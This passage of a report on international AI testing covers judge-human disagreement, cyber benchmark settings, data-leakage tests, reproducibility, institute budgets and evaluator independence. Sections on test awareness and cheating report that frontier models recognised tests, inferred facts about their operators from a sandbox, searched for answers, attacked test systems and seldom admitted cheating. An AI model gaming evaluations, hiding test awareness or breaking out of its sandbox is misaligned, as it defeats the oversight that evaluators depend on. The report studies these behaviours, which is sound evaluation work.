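Comparing languages is also difficult because each language had its own annotators. When Korea's institute compared the same tasks in English and Korean, 50 had passed in English but failed in Korean, and only 9 had passed in Korean but failed in English. The agents may have behaved worse in Korean, or the Korean annotators may have been stricter. Annotators do seem to differ. For Model B's English results on the 25 innocent but risky tasks, Australia's annex gives a pass rate of 12% and Japan's gives 28%, apparently from the same transcripts.

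### What a disagreement rate measures

Across all languages, Judge C disagreed with people about 23% of the time and Judge D about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Kenya's annex gives enough detail to rebuild one of the rates behind these averages. There were 77 fraud tasks in Kiswahili, and both agents attempted them all, which makes 154 transcripts. Judge C disagreed with Kenya's annotators about 19.5% of Model A's transcripts and 40.3% of Model B's, or 15 and 31 transcripts. Its overall rate was therefore

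(15 + 31) ÷ 154 = 29.9%

The exercise's definition excludes transcripts that people could not classify. If there was one such transcript, the rate becomes 46 ÷ 153 = 30.1%, a figure that also appears in the annex.

A judge that is right 70% of the time may not be good enough even for a first pass. Kenya's annotators passed only 50 of the 154 transcripts, so a judge that failed every transcript without reading it would have disagreed with them 50 times. Judge C disagreed only slightly less often than that, and Judge D disagreed more often, 58 times. On Hindi leakage tasks, Judge D disagreed with people 52% of the time, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

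The rate also does not show the direction of the errors. The judges were too lenient in most languages, often because they passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, they were stricter than people.

Institutes did not all calculate the rate in the same way, either. The main report gives Judge D a maximum of 41%, but the Hindi and Mandarin annexes both imply higher rates. Australia's annotators attribute part of the high Mandarin rate to transcripts they could not classify, which the definition should have excluded. Countries would have to settle such details before agreeing to accept foreign results.

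Disagreement was much more common than in February, perhaps because an agent's actions are harder to follow than a single answer. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet to avoid influencing the annotators, which could account for some of the rise.

Smaller institutes can contribute language expertise to joint tests without access to an unreleased model or a large computing budget. Singapore had the computers and software to run a test in Kiswahili, but it needed Kenya's staff to check whether the automatic scores were reliable.

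### Settings, prompts and broken tasks

The UK institute led the hacking strand. With the EU's AI Office and Australia's institute, it tested two open-weight models, E and F, on capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The three bodies started from common settings, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied one setting at a time. Kenya, Canada and Korea helped to analyse the results.

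The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. Two prompts that asked for more structured reasoning lowered its Intercode score to about 62% and 63%. Model F's score fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one of them and to 50.8% with the other. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts or from removing one of the agents' tools. In the pilot, however, prompts seemed to matter a great deal, so testers cannot assume that a setting that had no effect in an earlier test will have none in a later one.

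When temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried 142% more distinct commands on Intercode, but its score fell by 39%. Model F barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited randomness. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models' results.

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it mostly repeated itself, and doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This finding does not hold for the later Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at 100 million tokens.

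On about half of the Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Repeating the tasks reduced the uncertainty in the scores over the first five attempts, but further attempts made little difference.

Some failures were mainly due to faults in the test environment. The institutes searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of these faults, such as missing files and timeouts, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment apparently could not reach, and both models failed the task every time. These faults probably made the scores too low, although a better agent might have worked around some of them.

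Comparing scores between countries might not reveal such faults. If three institutes download the same task with the same wrong file name, all three will get similar but incorrect results. Someone has to read the transcripts or build the test separately to find the error.

### The same tasks in two environments

Korea and Singapore built theirs separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks that test whether agents leak sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. In one, the agent prepares handover documents for new employees and must leave out private details from their predecessors' files. Each task has 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about doing the job correctly and others about protecting data. None of the three models tested was fully correct and safe across all 12 tasks.

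The two institutes agreed on the tasks, the criteria and the main features of the agent, but each built its own simulated email, calendar and database tools. In both versions, another language model played the user. Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the first results, from 11 tasks. Each institute ran every task ten times with each model, for 660 runs in total.

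| Model | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea | Safety criteria met, Singapore | Safety criteria met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, closed | 39.4% | 8.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| Large, open-weight | 13.6% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Small, open-weight | 2.1% | 0% | 63.5% | 59.6% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order by how often their runs were fully correct and safe, but the institutes' scores differed widely. For the large closed model, the difference was 31 points, and chance would explain only about 11 if the runs were independent. Singapore's institute attributes the gap to differences in set-up and agent scaffolds.

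The strict scoring magnified those differences. If a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten in 35% of runs. If it meets each one 80% of the time, it will meet all ten in only 11%. Two institutes can therefore observe fairly similar behaviour and publish very different pass rates. Counting individual criteria gives closer results, but leaves few criteria to judge when an agent fails early. In Korea, the small model failed so early that 82% of the safety criteria never applied. Its score of 59.6% comes from only 47 judgements and shows little about how it would treat sensitive data if it could do the work.

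The grading differed much less between the two countries than the environments did. People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the judge on 18% of the safety scores in both countries, and on 6% of the correctness scores in Singapore and 7% in Korea. Narrow factual criteria probably helped, because it is easier for a judge to decide whether an email contained a password than whether it contained anything sensitive.

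A third government could reasonably conclude from this test that the large closed model was the best of the three, but it could not predict how often the model would leak data in its own offices, because the leak rate seems to depend heavily on the software around the model.

### How close this came to an interlaboratory comparison

Institutes in a key comparison work independently and submit their results before they see anyone else's. The 2024 pilot came closest to this among the Network's exercises, but Singapore corrected its GSM8K score after debugging its code with the others. This was sensible in an exercise meant for learning, but a government deciding whether to rely on an institute would care more about the first score, because an institute working alone has nobody to point out its bugs. The Network suggested that testers register their methods in advance next time.

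The language tests had a different design, in which Singapore ran most of the tests and the other institutes mainly prepared material and graded transcripts. The disagreements are good evidence about grading, but they don't show whether Canada or Kenya would have obtained the same transcripts from the same model.

The exercises are better evidence that countries can build a test together. Any single institute would have struggled to handle ten languages and thousands of translated prompts well, and the annotators found problems that the judges had missed. Doing so also requires agreement on what counts as a failure, which the chemicals and IT security arrangements reached only after long work on shared methods.

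In February 2025, Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with slightly different computing set-ups, but the report does not compare their scores with Singapore's. In the hacking strand, the three bodies first did baseline runs to check that their set-ups were consistent, then reported pooled results. Publishing the existing scores side by side would take very little work and would show how closely institutes agree when they follow the same instructions.

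The Korean and Singaporean institutes could learn more by exchanging test environments. If Korea's staff ran Singapore's version and also found that about 39% of runs were fully correct and safe, the difference in environments would explain the gap. If they still got 8%, the cause would be how each institute runs a test. Singapore has published its tasks and testing software, so a third institute could try this.

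## Shared protocols and the reproducibility of results

Korea and Singapore agreed on the tasks and criteria for their data-leakage test, but their scores for one model differed by 31 points. Competent teams can evidently get different results when they test the same model. Research from 2025 and 2026 partly explains why, and AI institutes have started to write common protocols.

### Two institutes, 200 questions each

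Suppose two institutes each draw 200 questions at random from the same large bank and put them to the same model. One reports a score of 62% and the other 50%. If chance were the only source of error, their expanded uncertainties would be

U₁ = 2√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200) = 0.069

U₂ = 2√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200) = 0.071

E_n, the accreditors' score that compares a difference with the stated uncertainties, is then

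E_n = (0.62 − 0.50) ÷ √(0.069² + 0.071²) = 1.2

A value above 1 is a failure. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1.5% of the time, so the institutes should look for another cause. Elicitation is an obvious possibility, because the first institute may have written better prompts or given the model better tools. The grader could also be the cause. If the model got 50% of the answers right and a judge model accepted 24% of the wrong ones, the measured score would be 62%. The judge in the Network's Japanese tests accepted a larger share of wrong answers than that.

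If each institute added an expanded uncertainty of 5 points for its choice of prompts, tools and grader, E_n would fall just below 1 and the two results would agree. But it is hard to know whether 5 points is the right amount. NIST has published a statistical method, AI 800-3, that separates the sources of variation in scores, such as question difficulty, and has tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks. With results from several institutes, a similar analysis could estimate how much a score depends on who ran the test.

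### Prompts, software, tools and graders

Evaluation results can depend on a choice as small as which character separates the worked examples in a prompt, the subject of the 2025 paper *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*.

Even an open-weight model is an imperfect travelling standard, because identical weights can behave differently. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five common ways of running a model, which can differ in how they format a conversation, split text into tokens and choose the next token. NAAIMES adds that companies hosting a model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in, and that answers vary even when the tester sets randomness to zero. It therefore advises testers to compare early results with published ones. This should catch a badly installed model, but it could also tempt a tester to keep adjusting until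 the scores match.

The scaffold can have a much larger effect. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The paper also cites a leaderboard on which one model's score varied by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. These differences suggest that an allowance of 5 points is too small.

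Some tests give noisy scores even when the setup stays the same. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs, under identical conditions, of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so two single runs would differ by 12 points or more about one time in nine. The agent acts differently each time, and the judge model writes new marking criteria for every run. Fixed automatic checks would remove some of this noise for tasks with an observable result.

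Developers also retire judge models. *CARE-MH* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Gemini models consistently gave lower scores than the original judges when regrading identical answers from a mental-health benchmark. If a developer retires the judge used in a British test, Kenya cannot repeat the grading exactly, even if Britain shares everything else. An open-weight judge would avoid this problem.

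### Computing budgets

Most published tests limit how many tokens a model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits to between 10 and 1,000 times their usual level. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cyber tests. A model could summarise its own work when its context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers to a task. It received feedback on whether each answer was right in only one of the experiment's two versions.

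Scores on hard mathematics, expert-knowledge and command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual token limits, while scores on medical questions levelled off early. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens.

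A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The institute estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A limit therefore lowers a model's measured "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. For the best models on the institute's cyber tasks, the 80% time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Two institutes that differed only in their token limits could therefore report time horizons that differ by a factor of about seven.

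These gains may not carry over to every kind of work. The institute expects extra computing to help less where feedback is poor. In the cyber tests, the software signaled when the model had succeeded. A real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking for medical advice gets no such signal.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests that it is being tested. Testers can search its written reasoning for signs that it has noticed, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody has a settled way to measure how often that happens.

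Agents can learn a lot about the environment they run in. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator, and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) presents a scaffold whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The paper still lists test awareness as a limitation.

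Repeating a test elsewhere does not help if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a government test. Ten institutes could all report the same reassuring result, and their agreement would make it look more trustworthy than it was. Publishing the details may not help either. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure stops working as a remedy once a system can game its own evaluation. On capability tests, a model might instead deliberately do badly. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR, an independent American evaluator, used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review helped it conclude that such underperformance was unlikely.

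### Cheating

The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside a task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer that runs the test. In one case, where a configuration error had made a cyber task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems and set off a security alert.

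The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models attempted to cheat at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. These are probably underestimates, because an automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts had succeeded, an institute that missed them would have reported a score 14 points higher than one that counted them as failures.

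Asking a model about its cheating cannot replace reading transcripts. When the institute asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results.

Even testers who find the cheating have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

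| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not consider any of them robust. A common scoring rule would make two institutes' figures easier to compare, but it would not make those figures robust. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the institutes would have to agree on the wording too.

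### What the institutes have agreed to do

The Network's members discussed good practice in San Diego in December 2025, and the AI Security Institute published eight areas of agreement the following February. The members agreed that testers should decide an evaluation's purpose before they start and choose settings suited to measuring either best-case or typical performance. Testers should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, state their uncertainties, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also check the quality of their results, even when money is short, and consider different languages and cultures.

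Members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a risk model, what testers should prioritise, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems. The eight points they agreed on are mostly principles, so the two institutes in the example could have followed all of them and still reported 62% and 50%.

The American institute strongly influenced this text. NIST says that the consensus reflects many of its own efforts, including the draft AI 800-2, released two weeks earlier. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft gives technical staff voluntary advice on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, but NIST's list of updates through December includes no final version.

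In July 2026 the Network completed guidance for outside testers that builds on the NIST draft. The guidance starts with the purpose of the test. The tester defines the ability being measured and explains why the chosen tasks represent it. A tester who picks an existing benchmark should read some of the questions, check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether they might have been in the model's training data.

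The tester then designs the protocol and experiments with elicitation. The guidance suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. This protects against inflated scores but leaves fewer questions for the final test. If the two institutes had kept only 50 of their 200 questions for that test, the same 12-point gap would have given an E_n of 0.6, and they would have passed. According to the guidance, these percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large question bank needs a smaller share for tuning.

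Testers should record the model version, the company hosting it, how much reasoning it was allowed and whether safeguards were on. They should attempt each question several times and check a sample of a judge model's marks against human ones. They should number each version of the code so that anyone can trace a result to the test that produced it. They should do a small trial run before the full one and keep complete logs from both the model and the judge. They should also look for bugs, cheating, unintended refusals and signs of test awareness, and report the uncertainty in their results.

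This is sound advice, and much of it would have prevented trouble in the joint tests. But the guidance covers only automated evaluations of models, and mainly capability tests built by others. It leaves out safeguard tests, agents, behaviour tests, expert assessments, studies of human uplift and the interpretation of results. Without guidance on interpretation, a government could follow every step and still not know whether a score was worrying. The UK's cyber test of Mythos Preview would also fall outside the guidance, because the model acted as an agent. The Network plans to work on agents next, where scaffolds, budgets and cheating cause the largest differences.

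### Fixed settings or best effort

Fixed settings make results comparable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes common test software for cybersecurity benchmarks that standardises nine settings where possible, leaves the questions and correct answers unchanged, and records every output. Two institutes that used it would probably get similar scores. But McFadyen and colleagues note that comparable results do not guarantee full elicitation. Both scores might be too low, because a prompt that suits one model can hold back another.

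A government worried about misuse wants to know the most a model can do, and attackers will not use a standard prompt. But free elicitation depends on the tester's skill and budget, and it can require privileges that other institutes lack. In the cyber evaluation that led to its 2026 incident, the AI Security Institute deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do. An institute that companies trusted less could not repeat that test, and might not want to after the incident.

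The Network's guidance offers a partial compromise. Testers comparing models should always grade them the same way, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find a model's best performance. Institutes could go further and publish two scores, one from common settings to check each other's competence and one from their best efforts to judge risk. E_n would apply only to the first, since a higher best-effort score may simply reflect better elicitation.

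The UK institute also wants testers to report how a score changes with the computing budget. A small institute could then repeat the low-budget tests and rely on a better-funded institute for the rest. Scores would have to change with budget in the same way at both institutes, which they could check first on one or two models.

Standards writers face the same choice. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisations RAND and Interface, warns that rigid standards could hold back a young field and proposes an EU body to keep updating them. NIST has moved in both directions. In August 2026 it released a draft framework for organisations to build their own tailored evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

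### Inspect and the risk of shared errors

Many of the differences between testers' results come from software, so sharing software should reduce them. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect in April 2024. Inspect sends prompts to a model, gives the model tools, runs conversations, calls a judge model and logs the results, so a tester can try another model without rewriting the evaluation. The institute has since released dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for building sandboxes, and a program for analysing transcripts.

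Paskov and colleagues call an evaluation portable if different organisations can easily run it. They distinguish portability from reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Portability matters most to small institutes. If Britain released the tasks from one of its evaluations, Kenya could rerun it on an open-weight model for little more than the cost of the computing.

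But shared software can spread a fault, just as a shared task can spread a wrong file name. Suppose ten institutes run the same code, each with a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points from chance, and a bug takes 5 points off every score. Averaging the ten results reduces the uncertainty from chance to 1.1 points but does not remove the 5-point error.

The 2024 pilot used two platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, according to NIST. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original settings, they would have had no gap between their results to investigate. Maintaining a second platform costs money, but at least one institute should probably run important tests on independent software.

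Making test questions public carries a different risk, because they can end up in a later model's training data and the model may then score well from memory. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to run evaluations while protecting both the test data and the model.

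Institutes could instead hold a secret bank of questions and draw a new sample for each test. They would need to keep adding new questions, because a developer that hosts the model could log the ones used in each test. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find bad questions, so a few trusted institutes would have to inspect the bank for everyone else.

### Is this measurement yet?

A metrologist might object that these protocols standardise a procedure without establishing what it measures. NIST has written that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid.

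In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes a related objection about benchmark scales. An extra degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but an extra point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. Lewis accepts that scores can usually rank models correctly, but denies that they show how much better one model is than another. If Lewis is right, an uncertainty of 7 points in a score doesn't tell us how uncertain we should be about the model's ability.

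Other fields, though, began measuring before they had a settled theory. Instrument makers sold thermometers with agreed fixed points more than a century before William Thomson proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, recall that physicists and psychologists still disagreed in the mid-twentieth century about what counted as measurement, while both kept developing it. They propose treating a benchmark as an instrument, with a written procedure, a known precision and a stated smallest difference it can detect. For two institutes that each draw 200 questions, as in the example, that difference is about 10 points. Measurement is also possible without a known true score, since metrologists regard every true value as unknowable.

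This reply justifies writing protocols and stating uncertainties now, but the comparison with thermometers has a weakness. Thermometer makers could always check their instruments against melting ice, which behaved the same way each time and did not react to being tested. The nearest equivalent in AI is an old open-weight model that institutes keep as a reference. It would stay the same but become less and less like the models governments worry about.

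Many government decisions do not require a scale that, like Celsius, measures the size of differences. A regulator may only need to know whether a new model is more capable than one already on sale, or whether it can do a specific dangerous task. Another government could act on Mythos Preview's takeover of the simulated network without knowing how much more capable the model was than its predecessor.

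## Budgets, staff and control over evaluations

The Network's ten members need staff and computing power to follow its guidance on testing, and they have very unequal amounts of both. They also differ in how much say they have over a test's design and what happens to its results.

### Money and people

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best funded of the national testers. It is usually reported to have about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That ratio is consistent with the British figure, which is about $83 million at $1.25 to the pound. Canada's 2024 budget gave its institute C$50 million over five years.

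The British and American budgets may both grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, or £40 million a year if spent over three years. In June, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to give the US centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

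An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still has to provide the money. In November, Congress had not settled funding levels for fiscal 2027, and a temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. One rough guess is that only a few hundred people worldwide work on frontier safety evaluation, though the number depends on whether AI company staff are counted. If that is about right, the UK institute alone employs perhaps a quarter or a third of them. Private auditors need the same skills, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for auditing firms to grow quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent challenges.

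Founding an institute seems to be much easier than equipping it to run tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, uses public information to assess 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation. On some indicators, including incident reporting and the ability to control how AI is deployed, fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had stable arrangements. The assessment covers governance in general, so it is only indirect evidence about countries' ability to test frontier models.

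### What a full-scale institute might cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* contains the most detailed public costing, for a proposed enlarged US centre called "CAISI+". It compares the proposed costs with budgets from mid-2025.

| Institute | Annual budget | Set-up cost | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | – | – |
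| US centre under the House committee's bill | $20 million | – | – |
| UK institute | About £66 million ($83 million) | – | More than 100 |
| Proposed CAISI+ | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | 80–150 |

The UK institute is already about the size of the smaller version of CAISI+. The US centre would need roughly 7 to 15 times its present budget, and set-up alone would cost at least 15 years of that present budget.

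Security seems to account for much of the set-up cost. Under the proposal, the centre would have only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But some tests require a model's full set of trained parameters, and storing these would make the centre a target for foreign intelligence services. It would also hold sensitive test material, such as questions about nuclear weapons design. The proposal therefore calls for an isolated facility that could resist attacks by other states, which neither AI companies nor existing data centres can yet do. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Without the secure facility, the centre could not safely host models, which would severely limit its tests.

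These numbers are only a rough guide. The ranges are wide, and a policy fellow on a six-month, part-time programme wrote the proposal to argue for a larger centre. CAISI+ would also research how to make AI reliable and advise the president in emergencies, so an institute that only ran evaluations could cost less. But the estimate for chips may be too low, because thorough tests now use so much computing power.

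Ten institutes of this size would cost $670 million to $1.55 billion a year and need 800 to 1,500 technical staff. Governments could probably find the money, since even the higher figure is small next to what AI companies spend. Finding the people would be much harder if only a few hundred now do this work. Someone could also steal a model from any of the ten institutes. Full-scale institutes in every member country therefore look unrealistic for the next few years, and most members will have to take part in some other way.

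### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Smaller institutes already contribute to joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how much control this role gives them. It assesses each evaluation along four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

They divide power into two kinds. One is design authority, which is control over what is tested and how. It can mean setting the framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, or only contributing content, such as tasks and translations, to a framework that others have set. In the Network's test of AI agents, for example, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, but Singapore supplied the guide for marking them.

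Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that a test requires. An evaluator has it if nobody can withdraw these resources at will during the funded period. A charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own, while free computing credits from a technology company count only partly, because the company can usually end them. Evaluators in rich countries can also depend on companies for resources. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies could supply most of its resources.

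Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use resources, including for how long and whether the evaluator runs the models itself. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform. Independence is whether the evaluator can, without anyone's approval, choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and continue its work. Adan and colleagues record credit separately because a person can be a co-author of a test they could not have run.

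### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025 that concerned African languages, institutions or users. They closely examined 47 of more than 200 sources and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Configuration | Who designed the test | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
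|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | The Network's language test | None |
| | | | The Network's agent test | Minimal |
| | | | A US test of medical models; a Spanish study of fetal scans | Not assessed |
| Dependent innovation | Africans | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| | Africans | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Limited to the analysis itself |
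| Constrained independence | Africans | Partly Africans | InkubaLM | Partial |
| | Africans | Africans | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |

Masakhane, a community of African researchers, controlled the design of its Uhura evaluation but not the infrastructure. It translated two sets of questions into six languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. Masakhane published the results independently, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of support.

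The two most independent projects were quite cheap. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. A foundation paid for the work's computing, about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. SAfriSenti, a South African team's collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, relied on university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

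Hospitals in five African countries contributed fetal ultrasound scans to the Spanish study, and researchers in Spain did all the training and analysis on a single consumer graphics card. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting images but had no documented part in the design or analysis. Because the work needed so little hardware, donating chips would not have given them a larger role.

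Adan and colleagues stress that design authority alone never gave African participants more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this link is partly built into their definitions, since they count being able to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But the definitions shape the result more than they suggest, because their scale defines partial independence as controlling the design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A project that controlled only its design could hardly have scored higher, whatever the researchers found.

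All twelve projects relied on temporary resources, and none reported having access to a model before release or to the inner workings of a company's closed model. None had a permanent evaluation team with its own computing and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but no publicly documented dedicated computing. The high scores for Sunbird and SAfriSenti are weak evidence about frontier models, because speech recognition and tweet classification need far fewer resources and no cooperation from an AI company.

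### Who led the joint tests and who ran the models

The African cases might reflect a lack of money. To check this, Adan and colleagues looked at what each Network member did in the three published joint tests, where most participants are rich countries. One record per member per test would give 30 records for the ten members, but the US missed the third test, which leaves 29. The report on the first test lists only its three leaders, so the roles of the other seven members are unknown, and only 22 records have a documented role.

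The table gives each institute's place in government and the number of exercises in which it had each role.

| Institute | Place in government | Documented role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Based at a public university | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | Part of the science and technology ministry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
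| Japan | Based in a government IT agency | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | Part of the industry ministry | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | A partnership of existing public bodies | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | Part of a state research institute | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with legal powers over companies | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | Part of the industry ministry | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
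| Kenya | A national institute with a multi-year mandate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all eight cases where an institute led an exercise or one of its strands, it also ran models. Institutes that did not lead ran models in only 5 of 14 cases. Singapore and the UK held six of the eight leading roles. Singapore's record is encouraging for other small countries, although few are as rich.

No record shows Kenya or Canada running models in any exercise. Canada is a rich country, so income alone does not explain who runs the models. It translated material, marked answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya's design role grew between the second and third exercises. In the third, four non-lead institutes contributed new tasks, measures or variations, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not also run models. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran hacking tests that others had designed.

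Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so work marked "not documented" may still have happened. The documents also do not show whether a country's role reflected choice or constraint. Canada and Kenya, for example, may both have preferred to specialise in languages. Two of the three joint tests also appear among the twelve African projects, so the two sets of evidence overlap. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which could settle some of these questions.

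Who does which work still matters to a government that wants to check foreign results. Kenya's staff found that the judge models were unreliable in Kiswahili, but they had no documented right to change the scoring or rerun the test. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test lead at least one group of tasks, run models directly, have written terms of access, and be free to publish separately and reuse the materials.

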